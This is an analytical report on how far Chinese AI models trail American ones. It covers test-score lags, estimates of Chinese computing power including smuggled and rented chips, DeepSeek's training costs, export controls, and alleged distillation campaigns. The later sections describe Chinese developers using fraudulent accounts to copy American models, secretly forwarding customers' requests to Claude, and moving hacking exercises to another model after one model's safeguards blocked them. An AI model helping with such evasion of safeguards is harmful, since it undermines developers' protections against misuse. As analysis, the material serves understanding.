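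The forward-looking lag is longer than the backward-looking one because, in these projections, Chinese models improve more slowly than the American frontier. The forecast is uncertain because scaling01 had to convert the Mythos score from Anthropic's own version of the index, and because a single strong release could change a company's trend. It can still be tested, since if no Chinese model has reached 161 by the summer of 2027, Chinese progress will have been slower than even the more pessimistic projection.

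UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, published a joint assessment of K3 a week after its release, covering only cyber skills. In a simulated attack on a company's network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. The testers turned off the American models' outer safety filters so that refusals would not count as a lack of ability. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the results are better evidence of how the models rank than of what they could do to a well-protected company.

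K3's overall cyber score has much wider error bars than the other models' scores. The testers could run only some of their usual tests, so they estimated the score from a single benchmark of 41 tasks, all involving the same piece of software. The network exercise also placed K3 ahead of GLM-5.2 and well behind the American leaders, so that ranking is fairly secure, but a precise estimate of K3's lag in months would not be.

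### Estimates up to December 2026

The main estimates cover different models, periods and skills:

| Source | Gap | What it compares | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 7 months on average (range 4–14) | Best Chinese and best American models | 2023 to December 2025 |
| Epoch AI | 4 months, or 6 under a strict rule | Best open-weight models and the frontier | January to May 2026 |
| Stanford's AI Index | 2.7% | Arena ratings of the best Chinese and American models | March 2026 |
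| CAISI | 8 months | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier | April 2026 |
| CAISI | 6 months | GLM-5.2 and the American frontier | June 2026 |
| UK AISI | 4–7 months | GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro, on cyber tests only | Mid-2026 |
| Epoch AI | About 5 months | Kimi K3 and the American frontier | July 2026 |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | About 3% | Best Chinese and best American models | After September 2026 |
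| Artificial Analysis | 18 points | Best Chinese and best American models | December 2026 |

Epoch AI has the longest series that directly compares Chinese and US models, and it shows Chinese models trailing by seven months on average. Epoch treats two models as equal if their scores are within one point. The gap was widest, at 14 months, in May 2024, when a Chinese model first matched GPT-4. The data stop in December 2025, so citing the average as the current gap leaves out K3 and everything else from 2026.

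The four-month series is more recent, but it compares open models with closed ones. In early 2026, that was nearly the same as comparing Chinese models with American ones. This will change if Chinese companies keep their best models closed or if an American company releases a stronger open model.

The British figures come from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026), a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders, reports that the institute used 70 tests of narrow cyber skills. GLM-5.2 came closest to Opus 4.6, released 4.3 months earlier, and V4 Pro fell between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, which is close to CAISI's result for V4. The lag was somewhat longer on exercises that required many successive steps.

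The newest result is much worse for China. Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) reports that on 8 December, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held the top ten places on Artificial Analysis's index. The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, was twelfth with 47 points, against 65 for Anthropic's Fable 5.2. In January the best Chinese model was only 4 points behind the leader.

The January and December figures are not directly comparable, because Artificial Analysis has since changed its index. The new version gives 60% of its weight to non-public questions and 55% to complex agent tasks (a question can be both). Chinese models had tended to do worse on both kinds. The recent change in the gap is more informative. In little more than a month, the best American score rose by 7 points and the best Chinese score by 1, widening the gap from 12 points to 18. That fits a burst of American releases,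 and Chinese companies may respond with their own.

Converting the 18 points into months requires knowing when an American model would first have scored 47 on the new version. Ahmed's forecast of a lag of up to nine months also suggests that Chinese models trail, but it is a separate estimate and can't be used to work out how many months the 18 points represent.

The December results also weaken the argument that Chinese models are cheaper. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 at an average cost of $1.01 per task, while Z.ai's GLM-5.4 scored 42 at $5.08. These two models don't represent their whole industries, but they show that CAISI's April finding about V4's cost may not hold for newer models.

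None of these estimates covers unreleased models or shows how much of a Chinese model's ability came from distillation.

### What would settle the disagreement

A shared set of held-out tests would help settle the dispute over whether Chinese models are near parity or lastingly behind, but only if both sides trusted the questions. American and Chinese testers could each contribute half of the tasks and let a third party run them. If Chinese models did much worse only on the American half, that result would support the critics of PortBench.

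CAISI can run open-weight Chinese models on its own servers, but it has to send its test questions to American companies' models through cloud services. Held-out questions can therefore leak more easily to American developers than to Chinese ones, unless the testers replace them regularly or the companies agree not to keep them.

The models also need equal budgets. CAISI limits the number of tokens each model can use on a task, so that a model cannot score higher simply by working longer. V4's tokens were cheap, so a limit in dollars might have allowed it more attempts at each task. Testers could report scores under both limits to show how much of the gap a customer can close by spending the savings on extra attempts.

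The last requirement is regular publication. CAISI published its evaluations of Chinese models irregularly in 2025 and 2026 and changed its tests between V4 and GLM-5.2. A report every three months, with some tests kept the same and the matching rule announced in advance, would show whether K3 started a trend or was an unusually good release.

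## How much computing power China has

The main argument for a lasting Chinese lag is that American companies have far more computing power. Nobody publishes China's total, so analysts estimate how many AI chips Chinese companies have made, imported legally, smuggled in and rented in foreign data centres, then convert the chips to a common unit and add them up.

The usual unit of AI computing power is the H100-equivalent. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that began shipping in 2022 and performs up to 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. A chip with half that speed counts as 0.5. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China had about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, counting chips acquired up to roughly the end of 2025.

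| Source of chips | Median | 90% range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | Company reports, shipment estimates |
| Imported legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Sellers' public accounts |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500–1.3 million | Indictments, press reports, simulation |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million | Tenders, press reports, simulation |
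| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | |

The range for the total runs roughly from the sum of the four low figures (1.75 million) to the sum of the four high ones (4.8 million). Adding them this way assumes that all four estimates are off in the same direction. If the errors are independent, some cancel out, and a rough calculation gives 2.2 to 4 million. The right range may be between these two, since a surge in Chinese demand would increase both smuggling and renting.

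A second ChinaTalk analyst estimated the total from the computing power Chinese companies would need to train and run their models, and also got about 2.8 million. The two analysts compared results only after finishing, but ChinaTalk trusts the number only to within a factor of ten, so the close match may be partly luck. A ChinaTalk reader found an official speech that put China's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. That equals 1.6 million H100s if the official meant 16-bit operations, or 0.8 million if 8-bit, compared with ChinaTalk's figure of 1.8 million for chips inside China.

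Estimates of China's share of the world's AI computing power differ mainly in what they count. Epoch AI estimates that the leading chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* gives Chinese companies just over 5%, counting Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips but no smuggled ones. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* says about 10% of the computing power since 2022 has ended up in China. ChinaTalk's estimate, which also counts rented chips, is 14%. ChinaTalk's numbers give about 6% and 9% under the two narrower definitions, so the three estimates are compatible.

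### Chips made in China

A factory prints circuits on a silicon wafer and cuts it into pieces called dies. An AI chip combines one or more processor dies with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies that feed data to the processor. AI chip output therefore depends on whichever runs out first, working processor dies or HBM.

The yield, or share of dies that work, falls quickly as dies get larger, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. In the simplest model, yield = e^(−D × A), where D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the die's area. In Epoch AI's example, a 137 mm² phone chip has a 70% yield. With the same density of defects, an 800 mm² die would have a yield of only 12%. The formula gives 18% at 665 mm², the size of each of the two dies in Huawei's 910C, and 35% at 400 mm², the size of each die in its newer Ascend 950. The 70% is an assumption,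 but the drop in yield at larger sizes shows why Huawei would choose smaller dies.

Estimates of Huawei's AI chip output in 2025 differ by a factor of four. Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 that year. Epoch estimates that it made 800,000. Foreign parts probably explain much of the difference. A teardown of Huawei's 910C chip found processor dies from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and memory from South Korea, so Huawei could assemble far more chips than it could have with Chinese parts alone. Kessler also had a reason to prefer a low number, since it would suggest that the controls were working.

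For 2026, Epoch's median is 1.5 million chips, and it models each source of memory separately:

- 750,000 chips use slower memory that Chinese factories can make in quantity.
- 430,000 use foreign HBM that Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled in by the end of 2025.
- 240,000 use Chinese HBM.
- 80,000 use HBM smuggled in 2026.

The total matches a Wall Street Journal report of Huawei's plans, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems because Epoch took the 750,000 figure from another press report of the company's plans. Epoch calls its smuggling figures highly speculative.

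Those 1.5 million chips equal about 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of what Epoch expects Nvidia to produce. Epoch also warns that Huawei's share could stay around 1% through 2028. That forecast counts only chips with Chinese-made HBM, so it leaves out chips with smuggled memory and those with the slower memory that half of the 2026 chips use. It relies on estimates by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis that China's largest memory maker will raise its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028.

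In 2025 a Huawei executive said Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the American restrictions, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. But in September 2026 Huawei's rotating chairman, Xu Zhijun, told reporters that supply was the bottleneck and that Huawei sells as many chips as it can make, Huxiu reports. Xu also said Huawei had passed Nvidia's share of the Chinese market. A seller benefits from making its product sound scarce and popular, but Huawei also postponed the worldwide launch of its AI chips because it could not meet Chinese demand, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026). The shortage is more believable because Huawei gave up foreign sales by postponing the launch.

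### Legal imports

Legal imports are the part of China's computing power that analysts know best, because Nvidia and AMD publish accounts. These imports have closely followed American export rules. After the controls of October 2022, Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 for China, with slower connections between chips but nearly the same processing power as the restricted models. The US government banned both a year later, and Nvidia replaced them with the much weaker H20.

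Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million H20 chips before April 2025, when the US began to require a licence to export them. ChinaTalk counts these as equivalent to 224,000 H100s because the H20 is slow at arithmetic. But the H20 moves data in and out of memory very quickly, which matters most when a model is answering users. ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than the H100 for that work. Counting in H100-equivalents therefore understates how useful these chips are to a company with many customers.

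### Smuggled chips

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, provided the model for later estimates. Its median estimate was that 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a range from under 20,000 to nearly 800,000. The paper argues for stricter enforcement, and a high estimate supports that argument.

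Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) combines two methods to estimate that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The diversion method starts from court cases and press investigations, which describe almost 300,000 H100-equivalents of diverted or missing chips. Two cases account for nearly 90% of that total. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a front company. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, of which Nvidia could find about 86,000. Epoch reduces the total because most of the allegations are unproven, then divides by the share of smuggling it thinks investigators detect. It puts that share between 10% and 80%, with a median of 25% based partly on detection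 rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

The resale method multiplies the number of Chinese dealers by the number of chips each sells. For 2024, Epoch adopts CNAS's assumption that 38 to 150 dealers each sold between about 200 and 12,000 chips. The diversion method gives a median of 530,000, and the resale method gives 700,000.

Epoch's estimate is 47% higher than ChinaTalk's because it counts about 23% more chips and assumes that more of them came from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which makes the average chip 19% more powerful. ChinaTalk's estimate is also sensitive to news. Its median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after the Supermicro case became public.

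Customs data provide a way to check estimates of chip smuggling without relying on dealers or detection rates. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips on that route alone.

The highest recent figure comes from SemiAnalysis. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, December 2026) says that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts had ended up in China. If an H100 and its share of the server and cooling need about 1.4 kilowatts, that is enough power for more than a million H100s. Newer chips do more work per watt, so the equivalent number of H100s could be higher. The figure probably includes some chips that arrived in 2026, which makes it compatible with the upper half of Epoch's range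 for 2025.

### Chips rented abroad

Chinese companies can also use chips that never enter China. ChinaTalk added up known projects, many of them in Southeast Asia, and multiplied the result to allow for undiscovered ones. The largest known project is a ByteDance cluster with Oracle in Johor, Malaysia. ChinaTalk asked the four big American cloud companies what share of their computing power serves Chinese customers, and none would say. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a blog post of May 2026, estimates that about 9 million of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents are available to rent, so the upper limit on what Chinese companies could be renting is high.

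ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use this pool for large training runs, because sending data over long distances causes delays. One reader replied that Chinese rules on sending user data abroad are the bigger obstacle. The objection is sound when a whole training run happens in one foreign data centre, because the chips there exchange data mostly with each other, but a single run split between Johor and Beijing would be much harder.

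### How the uncertainties combine

A small example shows which unknowns matter most. All its numbers are illustrative, and it covers one imaginary year.

1. A factory processes 40,000 wafers with room for 140 dies each. At a 50% yield, it gets 2.8 million good dies, enough for 1.4 million two-die chips.
2. Memory makers supply 4 million stacks. Each chip needs four, so there is memory for only 1 million chips.
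3. Assembly ruins a fifth of those, leaving 800,000. Each is worth half an H100, for a total of 400,000 H100-equivalents.
4. Investigators confirm 130,000 smuggled H100-equivalents. If they detect a quarter of all smuggling, the true number is 520,000.

The total is 920,000. The table shows how it changes when one input varies and the others stay fixed.

| Input | Lowest total | Highest total |
|---|---|---|
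| Yield, from 30% to 70% | 860,000 | 920,000 |
| Memory, from 2 to 8 million stacks | 720,000 | 1.08 million |
| Smuggling detected, from 80% to 10% | 560,000 | 1.70 million |
| All three together | 360,000 | 2.08 million |

Yield hardly affects this total because extra dies are useless without memory, though it would matter a great deal if memory became plentiful. The smuggling detection rate matters most because the calculation divides by it. Lowering it from 25% to 10% adds 780,000 H100-equivalents, while raising it from 25% to 80% removes fewer than 360,000. This is why published smuggling estimates extend much further above the median than below it. Knowing what share of smuggling is detected would narrow the total more than better intelligence on Chinese factories would.

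### From chips to useful work

A chip's advertised speed is a poor guide to how much work it does in a large cluster. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the newsletter Tech Buzz China, reports that one Nvidia GB300 has about five times the raw speed of Huawei's Ascend 950DT. The GB300 does about three times as much work when running models for users, but eight to ten times as much in training, where thousands of chips must constantly exchange results.

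By that measure, Chinese chips deliver only 50% to 63% of the training performance their raw speed suggests. Applying this to all the Chinese-made chips in ChinaTalk's count lowers the total from 2.8 million to about 2.4 or 2.5 million. Without the rented chips, it would be about 1.4 million. These adjustments are rough because Cunningham modelled Huawei's chips, and those from other Chinese makers may do better or worse.

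Inefficiency and downtime reduce the useful work further. Huawei has reported that a well-tuned training run used about 30% of its chips' theoretical speed. Cunningham assumes that failures and restarts leave only 40% to 75% of the time productive. Combining these figures puts useful work at 12% to 23% of the theoretical maximum. American clusters suffer similar losses, but Nvidia's software is more mature.

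Chinese chips can nevertheless train a large model. Meituan says it trained LongCat 2.0 on more than 50,000 of them. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter for each token of data. LongCat uses about 48 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters at a time and was trained on 35 trillion tokens, so it needed about 10²⁵ operations (6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion). Cunningham calculates that 50,000 older Huawei chips could do this in about 33 days. Meituan's claim is therefore plausible, but the company has not published how long the run took or how efficient it was. LongCat also performs below the leading models.

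DeepSeek had more trouble. According to Epoch, it tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei chips but went back to Nvidia's after Huawei's engineers could not get a run to finish. DeepSeek has never confirmed that it trained V4 from scratch on Huawei chips, and developers often don't disclose what hardware they use. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* found no indication of the hardware used for at least 40% of top models.

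Large training runs also need many chips in one place. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates from satellite images of cooling equipment and other evidence that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of 81,000 H100 chips. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China may have bigger sites that outsiders haven't found, so the Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese clusters as a lower bound.

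### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

In its December 2024 technical report, DeepSeek estimated that training V3 cost $5.576 million. It assumed that renting an Nvidia H800 chip cost $2 an hour and multiplied that by the 2.788 million chip-hours used. That many chip-hours would take about 57 days on the 2,048 chips described in the report.

The $5.6 million figure is believable for what it covers. V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, which implies about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Each chip would have had to run at about a sixth of its peak 8-bit speed. But the report said the figure covered only the official training run and excluded earlier research and experiments. The figure also left out salaries and the cost of buying the chips. When R1 caused a shock a month later, many people took the figure to be the price of a frontier AI programme.

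Others then claimed that DeepSeek was hiding a huge stock of chips. Alexandr Wang, who ran Scale AI, a supplier of training data to American developers, said DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s. SemiAnalysis also estimated about 50,000 chips, but thought only 10,000 were H100s, with another 10,000 H800s and 30,000 H20s. That mix is equivalent to about 24,500 H100s, about half of Wang's figure. SemiAnalysis put the cost of the servers at about $1.6 billion and thought DeepSeek shared all the chips with the hedge fund that created it.

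Later disclosures fit the SemiAnalysis estimate better. In the leaked transcript of a May 2026 investor meeting, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, put the company's stock at about 20,000 "H-equivalent" chips, according to 凤凰网科技. Liang presumably meant chips of the H100's generation. *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* (李 and 温, 2026) reports that an institution that invested in DeepSeek has since confirmed that the transcript is genuine. Huxiu warns that speech-recognition software produced the text and may have got numbers wrong.

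DeepSeek reported in *Nature* in September 2025 that turning V3 into R1 cost another $294,000, and acknowledged that it owned older Nvidia A100s and had used them in preparatory work. That figure also covers one stage of a longer programme. Cunningham thinks a model's final run may use a fifth or less of the whole project's computing power.

DeepSeek trained V3 mainly on H800 chips, which were legal when Nvidia sold them. *The H20 Problem*, a paper from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, blames the US government for taking a year to restrict the H800, though it also says DeepSeek's cluster probably broke a separate American rule on supercomputers. V3 is therefore poor evidence that smuggling made DeepSeek's success possible, or that the company could have succeeded without American chips.

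### Does computing power hold China back?

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that the company believes larger models are better but has not built them because it lacks the chips. He estimated that the largest American models use about 800 billion parameters at a time, while the largest Chinese ones use tens of billions. Matching the American size would take 50,000 Nvidia GB300s or 200,000 Huawei 950s for training alone. Liang also blamed China's shortage of experienced researchers on a lack of computing power, because people with few chips can run few experiments.

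Money would not solve the chip shortage quickly. According to 华尔街见闻's *4小时、118个回答，梁文锋内部交流回应一切*, Liang said the purchasing team would be doing extremely well if it managed to spend 20 billion yuan (nearly $3 billion) in 2026, because chips were hard to find at a reasonable price. Liang was asking for money to buy chips, so he had reason to describe a shortage, but not to admit that the money would be hard to spend.

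Liang's estimate of the consequences is much less precise. In one answer, Liang put the lag at 12 months, then 12 to 18, then 6 to 12, and then two years, achieved with a twentieth of America's computing power. Most of these figures are longer than test results suggest. Liang also thought that demand, more than computing power, would limit sales to businesses. A shortage of chips can therefore hold back research while still leaving enough to serve customers.

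Sceptics answer that China has chips it does not use. In March 2025, MIT Technology Review cited Chinese media reports that up to 80% of the country's newly built computing capacity stood idle. ChinaTalk's fictional Skeptic made a similar point about a million chips spread over small sites. The national total does look large enough. On paper, 50,000 GB300s equal roughly 125,000 H100s, about six times DeepSeek's reported stock but only 7% of ChinaTalk's count of chips inside China.

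But those chips belong to many owners, and most are already in use for other work. Their software and connections also differ by maker. Cunningham says developers can use each kind for a separate job, such as running tests or answering users, but has found little public evidence of anyone training one model across several makers' chips. The report of idle capacity dates from early 2025, and by late 2026 Huawei was selling everything it made.

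The sceptics' other argument is that developers can reduce the computing power they need by using only some of a model's parameters for each token. LongCat would have needed 33 times as much computing power if it had used them all. Moonshot's Kimi K3 uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs could complete K3's main training run in about 49 days, with a range of 33 to 146, while the same number of GB300s would need about five days. On this account, weaker chips make training slower and more expensive but don't prevent it.

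But a developer gains more from efficient methods when it has more chips. Chinese companies publish many of their methods, so American ones can use the same savings on much larger clusters. Liang described efficiency as a way to train a larger model with whatever chips DeepSeek has. Efficiency helps explain how Chinese developers stay within months of the frontier, but the chip shortage still limits the size of their models and the number of experiments they can run.

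### What the controls have done so far

Stockpiles have delayed the effect of American export controls. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in the last months of 2024, just before a ban took effect. Huawei also got about $500 million of processor wafers from TSMC through an intermediary, Sophgo, according to Epoch. Much of Huawei's 2025 production used these parts, and Epoch expects the memory to run out in 2026. Strong Chinese output in 2025 therefore doesn't show that the controls failed, and the expected shortage in 2026 may be partly a delayed effect of the controls.

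Both governments have also changed their policies repeatedly. The US lifted its restriction on the H20 in July 2025, and China then restricted imports of the same chip. Epoch wrote in April 2026 that American controls had loosened again on paper, but Chinese orders for Nvidia's stronger H200 were still unconfirmed when ChinaTalk made its count. A Chinese developer may therefore lack Nvidia chips because of American rules, Chinese rules or both, and attributing the lack only to American rules would exaggerate their effect.

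By late November 2026 the United States had tightened its rules again. According to *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026), the rules now limit Chinese access to overseas data centres as well as to advanced chips. Tencent and Alibaba have warned of delays and possible cuts to their expansion plans. These warnings are better evidence than most complaints about chips, because both companies are listed and have to answer to shareholders. Nanos and colleagues expect further American legislation. One pending bill, the Remote Access Security Act, concerns renting chips from abroad.

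### What would settle the dispute

The new rules affect the largest item in ChinaTalk's count just as the stockpiled memory runs out. If computing power is the main constraint, Chinese developers should fall further behind on private tests in 2027, train fewer large models, and ration access to them or charge more for it. The gap in test scores opened in early December, too soon after the rules for them to have caused it.

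Rental prices inside China would be a quicker test. Usable idle chips should be cheap to rent, so a high price for large, connected clusters would suggest that the idle chips are the wrong kind. The prospectus for DeepSeek's planned share listing may also show how much the company has spent on servers and leases. ChinaTalk wants the US government to make cloud companies identify their customers. That would replace the estimate of rented chips, the most uncertain part of the total, with something close to a count, though smuggled chips would still go unreported.

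## How much of the performance is copied, and what is unreleased

Test scores measure what a released model can do, but not how much of that ability the developer copied from another company's model, or what other companies have finished but not released. Both unknowns affect how to interpret the measured lag of five to nine months.

### How distillation works

Distillation trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Developers often distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about copying a competitor's model without permission, which a developer can do in several ways:

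- It sends the teacher a large number of tasks, saves the answers and trains the student to produce similar ones. This works best if the answers include the teacher's chain of thought (its step-by-step reasoning), because the student can then learn the method as well as the result.
- It asks the teacher to grade the student's answers, then trains the student to produce whatever earns high grades.
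- It has the teacher write practice tasks and the programs that check the solutions.

A student model can learn skills that its teacher model demonstrates, but it learns little directly about subjects the teacher refuses to discuss. It doesn't inherit the teacher's safeguards, and its developer still needs chips to train and run it. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls the benefits "very jagged", meaning large for some skills and small for others. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios conceded that copies do not match the originals' full capabilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*.

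Anthropic says its own experiments, whose data it has not published, show that a student model can gain dangerous biological or cyber skills even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects. It says this happens because general reasoning helps with almost everything.

### The allegations

OpenAI told a House committee in February 2026 that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American models, according to the Taipei Times (2026). It said DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs automatically and disguised where their requests came from. Later that month, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

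The reported numbers then grew quickly. Anthropic told senators in a June letter that Alibaba had made 28.8 million exchanges since April, Tom's Hardware (2026) reported. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) put Alibaba's total at 151 million between May and July. Most of the difference must come from the weeks after the letter, or from traffic that Anthropic traced to Alibaba only later. The September disclosure covers seven Chinese developers and gives totals for five.

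| Developer | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

The totals are a poor guide to which company copied most because they cover periods of very different lengths. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily rate was more than three times as high. Anthropic gives no totals for the other two companies, SenseTime and MiniMax. It says SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, and that MiniMax secretly ran a service reselling access to American models.

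The US government made its own accusations. A White House memo in April described "industrial-scale" campaigns but named no companies, according to Defense One (2026). On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun, another Chinese developer. They called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, CyberScoop reported. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (The Next Web, 2026) quotes the agencies as saying that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which does not mean that the government ordered them. On 30 September OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distillation, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026).

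### How good the evidence is

Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses, account data and other firms' observations. Some details are hard to mistake for ordinary use. In February, account data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

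Outsiders can't check any of this. For a dating-app fraud described in the same September publication, Anthropic listed web domains and a network address that other investigators could look up, but it gave no such list for the distillation campaigns. The agencies' advisory is some further evidence, but the agencies may have relied partly on what American companies told them.

Beijing rejects the accusations. PC Gamer reports that its embassy in Washington called the White House memo "pure slander", and EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports that its Commerce Ministry later described the American claims as "groundless and legally unsound". Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, told the state newspaper Global Times that distillation is common across the industry and that Anthropic wants to "kick away the ladder" (Chen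 and Zhang, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, 2026). His point about the technique is fair, but it does not answer the charge of using fake accounts and stolen credentials.

The companies have said almost nothing. None of the six that the agencies named replied to requests for comment, according to The Next Web. Their silence is weak evidence of guilt, because a company facing possible sanctions has legal reasons to keep quiet. Moonshot and DeepSeek are also preparing to sell shares and would not want investors to think their models depend on a competitor's.

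The companies making the accusations also have interests at stake. Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to list their shares in 2026, and Osmonbekov (2026), in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, asks how well Anthropic can defend its lead against Chinese competitors. That lead looks safer to investors if they believe that Chinese models are copies and that the copying can be stopped. Anthropic also supports export controls. Critics cite Chinese progress as proof that the controls have failed, but Anthropic argues that much of this progress comes from distillation rather than Chinese innovation. Fortune (2026) discussed the February accusation alongside Anthropic's own $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

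The allegations support measures that some politicians in Washington already want. A House committee approved a bill in April to publish a list of distillers and authorise sanctions on them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026). Beijing has threatened "countermeasures" if the United States tries to constrain Chinese models, according to Martindale's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

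Several Chinese developers probably copied from American models on a large scale, since the accounts are detailed and come from more than one company. The number of exchanges doesn't show how much better their models became as a result. If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges yielded 2,000 tokens of useful text, the total would be about 300 billion tokens, or 2% of the amount DeepSeek used to train V3. But developers use such data late in training, when a small number of good examples can change a model a lot. Some of the exchanges also served other purposes. Z.ai used most of its roughly 3 million exchanges in one ten-day period to clean up reasoning it had already collected, and Alibaba used Claude to help build its own research software.

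### When the tested model may be someone else's

Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude, returned Claude's answers as their own and saved them for training. This practice would directly affect the test scores. According to Anthropic, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period, and DeepSeek picked out customers who were using certain outside coding tools and forwarded requests from some of them.

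A tester who reached either company's model over the internet during those periods could have been measuring Claude some of the time. Anthropic does not say that this happened to any published test. Results from downloaded weights, like CAISI's for V4, are not affected.

### Looking for distillation in the speed of progress

If large-scale copying began at a particular time, Chinese scores might have started rising faster soon afterwards. To look for such a change, scaling01 calculated how quickly scores on Artificial Analysis's index had risen. Starting between August and October 2025, Moonshot and Z.ai improved faster than the American companies, although the Americans had more chips, data and experienced staff. This roughly fits the government's account, in which Moonshot's campaign began in mid-2025.

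scaling01 does not consider this a good estimate, and other explanations fit the same curve. Scores on the index cannot exceed 100, so models near the top have less room to improve. scaling01 adjusted for this and the difference remained. The remaining explanations are harder to remove:

- Catching up is easier than leading, because the leader has already shown which methods work.
- The index tests well-known skills such as coding, and developers can train specifically for those tests.
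- Moonshot and Z.ai were the fastest-improving Chinese developers. Anyone who picks the two fastest out of a dozen will find rapid progress, even if luck accounts for some of it.
- The period contains few models, so one or two strong releases could produce the pattern.

scaling01 found no similar catch-up on Epoch AI's broader index. If following were simply easier than leading, Chinese models should have gained on both indexes. Progress on only one suggests that they improved most at a narrower set of skills. But this can't distinguish distillation from training for the test, because both would affect the same skills. Anthropic says the copying concentrated on coding and tool use, which also carry a lot of weight in Artificial Analysis's index.

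scaling01 also proposed a test based on what American models refuse to do. They block many requests about hacking and biological weapons, so a model that learned mostly from them should be weak in those subjects. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 seemed to fit. It matched only Opus 4.5 on the British government's long cyber exercises, despite coming close to the newer Opus 4.8 on many of the coding tests that Z.ai reported.

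GLM-5.3 fits much less well. In September, Anthropic warned that GLM-5.3's hacking ability rivalled that of Claude Mythos, according to Ruberry. Yet Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos, which it never offered to the general public. If both statements are right, Z.ai did not get that ability by copying Mythos's answers. It may have learned from another American model. Anthropic says Z.ai's researchers built hacking exercises from public data, had another company's best model solve them after Fable's safeguards frustrated an earlier attempt, and used Claude Opus 4.6 to grade the answers. How much those answers contributed to GLM-5.3, and how much Z.ai's other training did, is unknown.

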